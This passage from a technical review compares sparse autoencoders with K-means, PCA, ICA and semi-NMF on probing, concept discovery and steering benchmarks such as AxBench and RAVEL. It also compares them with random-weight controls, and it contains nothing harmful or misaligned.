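The second dataset, MovieLens, contains a million film ratings by 6,040 users. Kozaczuk and colleagues trained two transformers on it. SASRec predicts the next film a user will watch, and BERT4Rec fills in films hidden from the user's history. The SAE and K-means had 1,024 components each and the same L0, while PCA and FastICA had 256. They used 32 queries, such as "Fans of Quentin Tarantino films", and counted a user as correct for a query if the user had watched at least three films from a matching list.

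| Method | SASRec: lift | AUC | Coverage | BERT4Rec: lift | AUC | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 2.53 | 0.692 | 98% | 2.38 | 0.690 | 98% |
| K-means encoding | 2.16 | 0.678 | 81% | 2.41 | 0.697 | 85% |
| FastICA | 1.99 | 0.610 | 91% | 2.08 | 0.580 | 83% |
| PCA | 1.65 | 0.576 | 82% | 1.60 | 0.592 | 90% |

The SAE and K-means did not differ statistically significantly in lift or AUC for either network. The SAE did significantly better than FastICA and PCA on both measures. Setting FastICA's small weights to zero may have worsened its results. Its sparse codes left 34% to 36% of the variance unexplained here, compared with 8% on the shopping data.

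The SAE gave a score to more of the correct users, but this did not improve the ranking as a whole, since its AUC over all users was no better than that of K-means. Comparing texts directly gave every user a score, but its lift was only 1.64.

Film titles also defined the correct answers, so the naming model may simply have recognised them. To test this, Kozaczuk and colleagues searched for users by age, gender and occupation, which the method had never seen. The text comparison's AUC fell to 0.54, close to chance, while the SAE reached 0.58 and 0.60. K-means also did better than the text comparison, so the benefit isn't specific to SAEs.

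The SAE and K-means differed most clearly in redundancy. Across five niche audiences, such as fans of David Lynch, K-means used 2.2 components for every distinct pattern of activity, while the SAE used 1. On the shopping data the figures were 2.8 and 1.1. This is probably because several K-means centroids can divide up one crowded region, whereas an SAE sums its latents to reconstruct the input, so duplicate latents add little.

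The effect on a list that someone would read is smaller. For the audience of the *Jurassic Park* films, the five most characteristic K-means components were all named after kinds of comedy. Kozaczuk and colleagues count the SAE's five as distinct concepts, but three describe low-grade action films from the 1990s. Across 20 such audiences, the SAE's top five names were significantly less alike than those from K-means, but the average cosine similarity between names differed by only 0.03 to 0.07.

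### Classifiers on raw activations

These tests compare dictionaries with each other. Someone who only wants to detect a concept can skip the dictionary and train a classifier on the raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs add anything to this approach.

They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task they trained classifiers on the last token's activation in Gemma 2 9B, using five methods that included logistic regression and regression on PCA components. The SAE classifiers were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes.

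Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on separate validation data and then measured it on the test data, because choosing on the test data would favour whoever tried the most methods. They did this once with only the five ordinary methods and once with SAE classifiers added. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAEs slightly lowered the average test score.

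The researchers expected SAEs to help when data was poor, because a small set of meaningful latents should be harder to overfit. They tried as few as two training examples, very unequal classes and wrong labels, and found no meaningful improvement in any of these cases. SAE classifiers also often generalised worse to test data that differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French texts because it did not respond to the French phrase.

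An earlier report from Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce such a result. When they took each latent's highest value over all tokens, SAE classifiers beat ordinary classifiers in 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%, but the ordinary classifiers still used only the last token. When the researchers gave the ordinary classifiers a learned way to combine all the tokens, SAE classifiers beat them in only 8.7% of tasks.

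The study used PCA only as a preprocessing step for regression and did not test K-means or NMF, so it doesn't show whether any of the three would make better dictionaries than SAEs. A classifier trained on the raw activation can use any direction that separates the labels, while an SAE classifier can use only the information the latents preserve. A classifier trained on a dictionary from another of these methods would have the same disadvantage unless the dictionary preserved the whole activation, as a full PCA does. The results therefore cast doubt on using sparse dictionaries to detect known concepts.

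### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply in *Position* that such tests do not measure what SAEs are best at. To train a classifier, a researcher must already know which concept to look for. An SAE produces a list of candidate concepts first, and the researcher can then pick those that answer a question, such as what makes people click on a headline.

Their main example is work by Movva and colleagues (2025), who trained an SAE on vectors representing texts, selected the latents that best predicted an outcome, and had a language model describe them. They used the descriptions as hypotheses, for example that headlines about a certain theme get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling, counting word sequences or using the original vectors without an SAE. Human raters also found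 the hypotheses more helpful.

Peng and colleagues add that errors in a latent do less harm when it is used to suggest hypotheses than when it is used for detection. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the texts for that concept directly, without the latent, and find out if the hypothesis is wrong.

Two cases from Kantamneni and colleagues support this view, although the researchers draw a more sceptical conclusion. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. This led them to discover that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. Another latent led them to sentences that a standard grammar dataset had wrongly labelled as correct. They could reproduce both findings with ordinary logistic regression, but they tried this only after finding the patterns with the SAE.

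The argument supports using an unsupervised dictionary, but not an SAE in particular. K-means, NMF and ICA also work without labels, and a language model can describe their components in the same way. Peng and colleagues report no comparison that applied these methods to the same text vectors as the SAE. The closest is topic modelling, but it often uses word counts, so its poorer results may be due to the input as much as the method.

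Peng and colleagues mention precision as one property that could favour SAEs. In a study of how a language model writes rhymes, a component for "rabbit" showed that the model had planned the rhyming word before starting the line. A component for animals in general would not have shown this. Finding many such specific concepts takes a wide dictionary, which rules out PCA and standard ICA but not K-means or semi-NMF. Kozaczuk and colleagues' results suggest that a wide K-means dictionary would find many of the same concepts as an SAE but repeat them more often. A fairer test of the discovery argument would be to run the main experiment with K-means and semi-NMF at the SAE's width, and count how many distinct hypotheses from each method hold up on new data.

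## Steering and editing models with the features

A component can predict a labelled concept even if the network never uses that component. In an intervention, researchers change only the component and keep the input and the rest of the activation the same, so any change in the output is caused by the intervention. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures the effect only on separate classifiers, not on the network's output.

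Researchers mainly intervene in two ways. Steering pushes activations along a component's direction to see whether the model starts writing about the concept associated with that component. An interchange intervention copies a component's value from one input to another to see whether the fact associated with the component changes while other facts stay the same.

### How steering works

In its simplest form, steering replaces an activation x with x + αd, where d is the component's direction and α is the strength. The model then continues its computation from the altered activation. With an SAE, researchers can also clamp a latent, which means fixing its value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this in four steps:

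1. Encode and reconstruct the activation, and record the reconstruction error.
2. Set the chosen latent to α and leave the others unchanged.
3. Decode the edited code.
4. Add the recorded error back, so that the model doesn't lose what the SAE failed to capture.

Clamping gives x + (α − z)d, where z is the latent's original value. It therefore differs from simple addition only in accounting for how active the latent already was.

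The effect of steering depends heavily on its strength. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give the example of a latent for hair. At low strength, steering with it didn't change the model's sentence about a woman in the distance. At a well-chosen strength, the model wrote about a girl with messy hair, and at high strength it kept repeating the word "hair".

Steering scores therefore have to reward answers that express the concept, but not if they are gibberish. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately on whether it contains the concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero.

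In Jørgensen and Hansen's tests, a model with a latent for alcohol clamped correctly translated "good evening" into French, then warned the user to drink responsibly. The answer scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, giving an overall score of 1.5. With a latent for China clamped, the model answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending sights in Beijing. That answer scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

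### Semi-NMF and groups of neurons

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, by Shafran, Geiger and Geva, has the closest comparison of a classical method with SAEs at steering. It applies semi-NMF to the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. An MLP layer multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's output direction and adds the results to the residual stream. Each semi-NMF component is a small group of neurons (1% of the layer's neurons in the two larger models), so the layer's own weights determine what the group adds to the residual stream.

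For training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote ten sentences on each of 20 concepts, which the researchers had drawn at random from a public list of SAE labels. They split the activations from these 200 sentences into 100, 200, 300 or 400 components and compared them with three alternatives:

- **Public SAEs**, trained on the outputs of the MLP layers. The researchers sampled 100 latents per layer.
- **Small SAEs**, with 100 latents, trained on the same neuron values from the same 200 sentences as semi-NMF.
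- **Difference-in-means**, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral text from the average on text about a concept. It used 72 sentences of each kind per concept, and only in the steering test.

The detection test measured whether a component responds to what its label describes. GPT-4o-mini wrote five sentences that fitted the label and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the component and any token's activation. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the average for the fitting sentences and the average for the neutral ones. A score of zero means no difference and, with natural logarithms, 0.7 means the average similarity is about twice as high for the fitting sentences.

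More than 75% of the semi-NMF components scored above zero. In Llama, the average score was about 3.0 in the first layer, 0.8 in layer 12 and 0.5 in the last layer. Semi-NMF generally matched or beat the public SAEs, and it beat the small SAEs. Adding components usually raised its scores but lowered them in layer 12 of Gemma.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva tested steering on 100 components per layer in Llama and Gemma. The models continued the prompt "I think that" while the researchers pushed along each component in both directions at seven strengths. They defined strength by how much the push changed the model's next-token predictions, which made strengths comparable between methods. They generated eight continuations per setting, or 112 per component. GPT-4o-mini graded the continuations for concept and fluency, and each component kept the score of its best setting. On a sample of 50 continuations,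 these grades had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human grades.

Semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means. But the effects were modest. In Llama, semi-NMF's average combined score ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, on a scale from 0 to 2.

### Other differences in the comparison

Semi-NMF decomposes individual neuron values, while the public SAEs decompose the layer's output, where the contributions of all neurons are already mixed. Semi-NMF's advantage could therefore come from using neuron values rather than from the factorisation.

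The small SAEs remove this difference, but they were trained on only 200 sentences, probably a few thousand tokens, whereas Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on billions. Shafran, Geiger and Geva trained 252 small SAEs and had trouble finding good settings, because a weak sparsity penalty gave dense codes and a strong one left many latents dead. Their result is good evidence that semi-NMF works better on very little data. They didn't test semi-NMF beyond 500 components, so it is still unknown which method would steer better with thousands of components and plenty of data.

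Width also affects what the components represent. A hundred components fitted to 20 topics are likely to be fairly broad. A random sample from a wide SAE probably contains many narrow latents that are hard to express in text that follows "I think that".

In the detection test, the public latents kept their published descriptions, while GPT-4o-mini wrote new ones for semi-NMF and the small SAEs. In the later layers of the steering test, the labels for all methods came from the words that a component's direction makes more or less likely, so checking whether the direction produces text about those words is partly circular. A high score shows that the label describes the direction's effect, but not that the component tracks the concept in the input.

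Finally, keeping the best of 14 settings inflates the scores. If a component has no effect and its 14 average scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best will typically be about 0.17 above the true mean. This raises every method's scores, but it raises the noisiest scores most. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the steering strength on one set of instructions and scoring it on another.

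Shafran, Geiger and Geva also ran an experiment on weekdays that doesn't depend on a language model's grades. In GPT-2 Large, they found that the components for the seven days shared a core group of neurons and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core group raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score and lowered nearly all the others. This suggests that the parts of these components have separate and sensible effects, which comparing whole components can't show.

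### Changing one fact and leaving others alone

A steering test with an open-ended prompt doesn't show what else the intervention changed. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark that penalises such side effects. It covers facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

For example, the language model Llama 2 7B is given the prompt "Paris is in the continent of". The researchers replace the components thought to represent the continent with the values they have for a prompt about Tokyo, which should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". They then make the same replacement for the prompt "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The score is the average success rate on the two kinds of test.

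| Method | How it finds the components | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | replaces everything | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | a classifier picks them | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | a classifier picks them | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Individual neurons | a mask trained on interventions | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | learns a subspace from interventions | 56.5% | 57.3% |
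| Multi-task DAS | as DAS, but also trained to avoid side effects | 60.1% | 65.6% |

PCA did no better than replacing the whole activation. The SAE scored eight to nine points higher than PCA but lower than individual neurons. The comparison with neurons is uneven because a classifier picked SAE latents that predicted an attribute, while training picked neurons that changed the answer. The SAE also lost some information in reconstruction, unlike PCA and the neurons.

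In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of trained mask to select SAE latents, principal components and original coordinates, so the selection method no longer differed. Neither SAEs nor PCA generally beat the original coordinates, and DAS did best. The SAE's disadvantage against neurons in RAVEL therefore did not come only from how researchers chose the latents. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on this benchmark, reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods, so individual directions may not be the best units for this purpose.

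A method that starts from K-means beat SAEs at isolating concepts and beat the trained mask on neurons in five of eight tasks. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) used it to divide the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B into as many as 32,000 clusters. Each cluster has a centroid and ten directions that describe how activations vary around it, much like the local PCA of Budd and colleagues.

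Its centroids also steered better than SAE latents in most settings, typically with about twice the score. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues steered by moving the activation x part of the way towards a centroid μ, using (1 − α)x + αμ. Unlike simply adding a direction, this removes some of the original activation, so part of the gain may come from the form of steering rather than from the clusters.

### AxBench and simple baselines

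AxBench tests steering on a larger scale and includes methods that don't decompose activations. Wu and colleagues studied two layers in each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the public labels of Gemma Scope latents. The training set for each concept had 72 answers containing it, written by a language model, and 72 answers without it. The supervised methods learned from these examples, while the SAE method used the latent that the concept's label came from.

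The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is the AUC for telling whether a passage contains the concept.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: asking the model to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA: training a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1: training one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
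| SAE, latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference-in-means needs only a subtraction, yet it beat the SAE on both tests. Even a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 on detection.

The PCA result in AxBench is weak evidence about PCA as a dictionary method. For each concept, Wu and colleagues fitted PCA to the answers that contained it and used only the first component. Because all of these answers contain the concept, PCA may remove much of it when subtracting the mean. But including the neutral answers made no significant difference, so the direction of greatest variance may instead have had little to do with the concept. A dictionary fitted to general text would have thousands of components to choose from. Shafran, Geiger and Geva cite AxBench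 as a reason for leaving PCA out of their own steering test, but AxBench didn't test PCA as a dictionary of this kind.

The benchmark also puts SAEs at a disadvantage when a public label is wrong. The supervised methods learn from text written to fit the label, while the SAE has to use a latent that may represent something else. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the result. When they used the training examples to pick a better latent, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. This suggests that the latents that detect a concept best aren't the ones that make a model write about it.

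### What the replies changed

Arad and colleagues explain this by distinguishing latents that respond to the input from latents that affect the output. They found the first kind mostly in early layers and the second mostly in late ones, and few did both well. One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it only made the model repeat "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school".

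They therefore gave each latent an output score. They amplified it once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured whether the words that its direction favours became more likely. Dropping latents with low output scores raised the average on AxBench for the 9B model:

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
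| SAE, Arad and colleagues, high output scores only | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |

In layer 31, most of the improvement came before any filtering, so it must be due to other differences in procedure. The filtered scores also cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the LoRA scores cover all 500. The filtered scores show that people can identify in advance which latents will steer well, but not that an SAE has a good latent for every concept someone might ask for.

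Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the descriptions written by language models with the tags that users give their posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They gave a latent a tag such as "baseball" if the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active predicted whether the post had that tag. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, dropped latents with low output scores and used the 50 best matches. They then clamped each latent at 20 strengths and chose the best strength by cross-validation.

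On several of the sites, the SAE latents scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA but below prompting. They nearly matched prompting on the concept grade alone, so their disadvantage was mainly in fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model, useful for research but less so for products.

The choice of latents seems to explain much of the improvement. Latents from the new procedure steered better than random ones even with their old public labels, and leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. Jørgensen and Hansen also list choosing a separate strength for each latent as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had already chosen a separate strength for each concept.

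The full title of their paper says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", which is a stronger claim than the results support. The scores for LoRA come from AxBench, which used different layers and concepts. Tags are simpler than many public labels, and prompting improved with them too. The procedure didn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with public SAEs. But some scores may be too low because the grading model made mistakes. When a latent for ornithology was clamped, Gemma described Walt Disney as a rather plain bird, but the grading model gave the answer 0 for the concept.

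The replies overturn AxBench's strongest conclusion about SAEs, since some latents steer much better than its averages suggest. But they don't show that SAEs are better than other dictionaries, because nobody selected components from PCA, ICA or semi-NMF in the same way.

### One steering procedure in three representations

In most of these comparisons, the methods also differ in their labels, training data or form of steering. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization in Graph-Based CFD* (Hu, Glatt and Liu, 2026) comes closer to changing only the representation. The researchers used a neural network that predicts how fluid moves past a cylinder. Such a network can predict the right swirls behind the cylinder at slightly the wrong times. They tested whether steering could shift the network's predictions by eight time steps, about a third of a cycle.

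The network computes 128 numbers for each point in the fluid. Hu and colleagues applied the same procedure to these raw numbers, to their principal components and to the latents of an SAE with a width of 1,024:

1. Find pairs of components that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine.
2. Reduce each component's pattern in space to eight main modes.
3. Rotate each pair by an angle that changes smoothly over time, which moves the oscillation forwards or backwards without changing its size.
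4. Adjust the angles until the predicted flow is as close as possible to the target.

Steering with the SAE closed 26.1% of the gap to the target, compared with 16.0% for PCA and 4.1% for the raw numbers. Simpler interventions on SAE latents failed because a fixed change can't shift an oscillation in time. Adding a constant had no effect, and rescaling or clamping made the predictions much worse.

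PCA kept all 128 components, so its lead over the raw numbers must come from the choice of axes. The SAE's lead is harder to explain because it has eight times as many components, and therefore many more possible pairs. Hu and colleagues credit sparsity, which they say separates the oscillation from other parts of the flow, but they didn't test a narrower SAE or another wide dictionary.

The study covers one flow and one time shift, and the researchers chose the settings on the same data they used for the final scores. That choice can't explain the ranking, because all 15 SAE settings closed at least 21.3% of the gap, more than the best PCA setting. Even the SAE only reduced the typical error from about 1.15 to 0.99 times the typical size of the target values.

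### What successful steering leaves open

Adding a direction to a model's activations can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. For example, adding the direction that the output layer maps to "hair" in the last layers will make a model write "hair", whatever features normally determine its output. Steering can also push activations to values that no real input produces. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues use interchange interventions, which copy a value from a real input.

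Even copying a component's value from one text to another can mislead. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for French text and −1 for English, but later layers ignore it. The second controls the output language, but it is 0 for all of these texts because the model normally sets the language another way. A component that points halfway between the two coordinates distinguishes French from English perfectly. Copying its value from a French text to an English one also changes the second coordinate, so it can switch the output to French even though the model doesn't normally use this component to set the language.

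Copying this component's value from an English text to a French one changes the French activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The second coordinate is no longer 0, so the model may switch to English, although it normally uses neither coordinate to choose a language. Deleting the component would also be misleading, because it gives (0.5, −0.5), which disturbs the second coordinate.

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering would confirm a latent's true label. But a component labelled "French or English" could pass both a detection test and an intervention without being part of how the model chooses a language. Conversely, a latent that fails to steer may still matter for an intermediate step. Arad and colleagues found that latents in the middle layers tended to score low both as detectors of input words and as influences on output words.

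Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random weights did about as well as ordinary ones at causal editing, so a good score on an intervention test may not require a fully trained dictionary.

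## What random controls score on the same tests

A high score is evidence for a dictionary only if a dictionary without learned features would score lower. Researchers check this with random controls, in which part of the method or the network is random. Suppose a trained SAE scores 0.72 on a probing test, PCA scores 0.60 and an SAE with random directions scores 0.69. The trained SAE beats PCA by 0.12, but the SAE with random directions beats PCA by 0.09, so most of the lead must come from something the two SAEs share, such as their width or the sparsity of their codes.

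A trained SAE may have the right features even if a random control also scores well, because the test may be too coarse to distinguish the two. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues built three controls by giving part of an SAE random values and limiting how far training could change them:

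- Frozen decoder: the directions keep their random values, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start at random and may turn, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights keep their random values, so chance largely determines which inputs activate a latent. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

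These controls and ordinary SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens, using activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. Every SAE had 32 latents per activation dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma. Causal editing is the RAVEL test, which changes one fact about an entity and checks that other facts stay the same.

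| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

For interpretability, measured by the detection version of auto-interpretation, the trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.87, where guessing would give 0.5.

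In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues compare random controls with trained SAEs on four tests: 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The control score for probing came from the frozen decoder, and the other three came from the soft-frozen decoder. No single control came this close on all four tests. The probing scores use only one latent. With five latents, the trained SAE led the best control by 5 points and the soft-frozen decoder by 13.

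The frozen decoder in the table is also only partly random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to match the covariance of real activations, which is the information PCA uses. When they instead drew directions equally likely to point anywhere, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and probing accuracy from 0.69 to 0.67.

Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a control on each of three measures, across both Gemma layers and Llama. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing with one latent and 20 for causal editing. They ran each setting only three times, so some of the other differences may also be real. Most of the controls therefore don't fully match trained SAEs, but many of the gaps are small considering that the controls' directions or activation patterns are mostly random. On explained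 variance, soft-frozen versions of the newer SAE types did as well as a fully trained SAE of the basic type, which several of the comparisons with classical methods used.

The causal-editing results are informative mainly for layer 12 of Gemma. An edit with no effect would never change the targeted fact but would always leave the other facts alone, so its average score would be about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, whether trained or partly random. One control on Llama explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The trained SAEs probably changed few facts on these layers, so a control could score about as well without changing many either.

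### How much the controls could still learn

A soft-frozen direction can turn 37 degrees from its starting direction, to a cosine similarity of 0.8, which leaves room for real learning. It can be 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.02. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions would reach about 0.09. Training can raise the similarity to about 0.6 for whichever feature a latent is learning. The remaining random part is nearly perpendicular to other features too, so it resembles noise more than a wrong feature.

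Korznikov and colleagues use the same geometry to argue that the control can't have learned the features. They calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying within the 0.8 limit of a given feature is less than one in 10³¹⁵. This rules out close alignment for almost all features, but partial alignment is still possible and may be enough to score well on these tests.

They also tightened the limit:

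| Minimum similarity to the start | Largest possible share of a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

Probing and editing scores fell only slightly, so they don't depend much on how closely a direction matches a feature. However, the strictest version could still learn something, because its value of 0.31 is more than three times the best value expected by chance.

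The idea for this control came from training an ordinary JumpReLU SAE. After 5% of the training steps, it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its directions had barely moved. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesise that an SAE may reconstruct activations mainly by choosing well among nearly random directions. This would help explain why Ghosh and colleagues found that reconstruction levels off long before the dictionary stabilises.

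Freezing the decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn, so it is a weak control for tests that depend only on the encoder. Two such tests are sparse probing, which uses the codes, and auto-interpretation, which uses the inputs that activate a latent. David Chanin confirmed in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that shuffling a trained SAE's decoder directions leaves both scores unchanged.

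The frozen encoder is a better control for them, and it did worse. Its probing accuracy with one latent was 0.64, about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues reported for individual coordinates of the activations at this layer. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, though that is still a substantial share for latents with random encoder weights. Korznikov and colleagues attribute part of the probing result to chance matches in such a wide dictionary.

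In Kozaczuk and colleagues' synthetic test, the soft-frozen control performed about as well as the trained SAE only in low dimensions. The test used 19 latents per dimension in the lowest dimension tested and about 2 in the highest. The researchers did not include the control in their experiments on real data, where the SAEs had four latents per dimension.

This doesn't contradict the results on Gemma, because Kozaczuk and colleagues could compare components with known features. A trained SAE may have better directions than a soft-frozen one even if the two score almost the same on the usual language-model tests. Width may also matter, but Korznikov and colleagues used 32 latents per dimension throughout, so it is unclear whether their controls would score worse than trained SAEs at smaller widths.

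### Fully random autoencoders

Chanin also tested an SAE with a random encoder and decoder. It was a copy of a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, and a single threshold for all latents kept L0 at about 125. Besides Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), the table includes Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), a similar SAEBench test that removes the latents for a misleading cue, such as gender. The audit used smaller versions of several tests here, so these scores are comparable only with one another.

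| Test | Trained | Directions shuffled | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Auto-interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

The trained SAE scored higher than the random one on every test, so training affects these scores. But the random SAE did surprisingly well at probing, scoring 0.744. Guessing gives 0.5, so the random SAE achieved about two thirds of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Chanin points out that someone who saw only this score might mistake the random SAE for a weak but meaningful one.

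Results differed on causal editing, where the fully random SAE scored 0.29, while the controls of Korznikov and colleagues with only one random half scored between 0.55 and 0.64 at the same layer. The two studies used different SAEs, but the gap suggests that a trained half can partly compensate for a random one. The shuffled SAE, whose halves are both trained but no longer fit together, did no better than random weights. Good editing therefore requires an encoder and a decoder that work together, but this doesn't mean each direction has to be one of the network's features.

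RAVEL also trains a mask that selects which latents to edit. With tens of thousands of latents available, the mask may be able to combine many imprecise directions into one useful change, which would make the score a poor measure of individual latents.

### Autoencoders on untrained networks

All the controls so far leave the language model intact. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, instead trained ordinary SAEs on networks with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

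- the trained model
- the model before any training
- the model with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained vectors for input and output tokens left in place
- the trained model with new random noise in place of a token's vector each time the token occurs

The noise version removes any consistent link between tokens and activations, so descriptions of the text should fail to predict when its latents activate.

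The SAEs were TopK SAEs with 64 latents per dimension and an L0 of 32. Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing, the version of auto-interpretation that uses marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version scored near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised networks. The gap in auto-interpretation scores was larger in the smallest model. For some of the models, they also tried training on ten times as much data or using other widths, and the overall pattern did not change.

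An untrained network can have interpretable latents because it still processes real text. Each token starts with its own vector, and random layers don't erase the differences between tokens. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one latent responded to the word "papers". Its description correctly mentioned written documents such as academic papers and court documents, even though the network had learned nothing about documents.

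A random linear layer can preserve sparsity. If an activation is a sum of features, f₁w₁ + f₂w₂, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix M, the result is f₁(w₁M) + f₂(w₂M). The layer changes the feature directions w₁ and w₂ but keeps the strengths f₁ and f₂, so codes that were sparse before the layer can be equally sparse after it. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks with a ReLU could make data easier to represent sparsely, even when the input was Gaussian noise. They leave open whether the latents in random transformers come mainly from structure in the text or from the network making its input sparser.

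Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate trained from random networks, the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens. This entropy is zero if all the activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, the entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way.

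The noise version also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. The trained model differed in that some of its latents had both high entropy and a high auto-interpretation score, meaning a single description covered activity on many different tokens. In the randomised models, latents that responded to more tokens generally had less accurate descriptions.

This also affects how to read the interpretability ratings of other methods. In Liu and Han's audit, the token alone was enough to reproduce the activations of many clearly labelled ICA components. An untrained network might contain similar components, so a clear label is weak evidence that such a component reflects anything learned.

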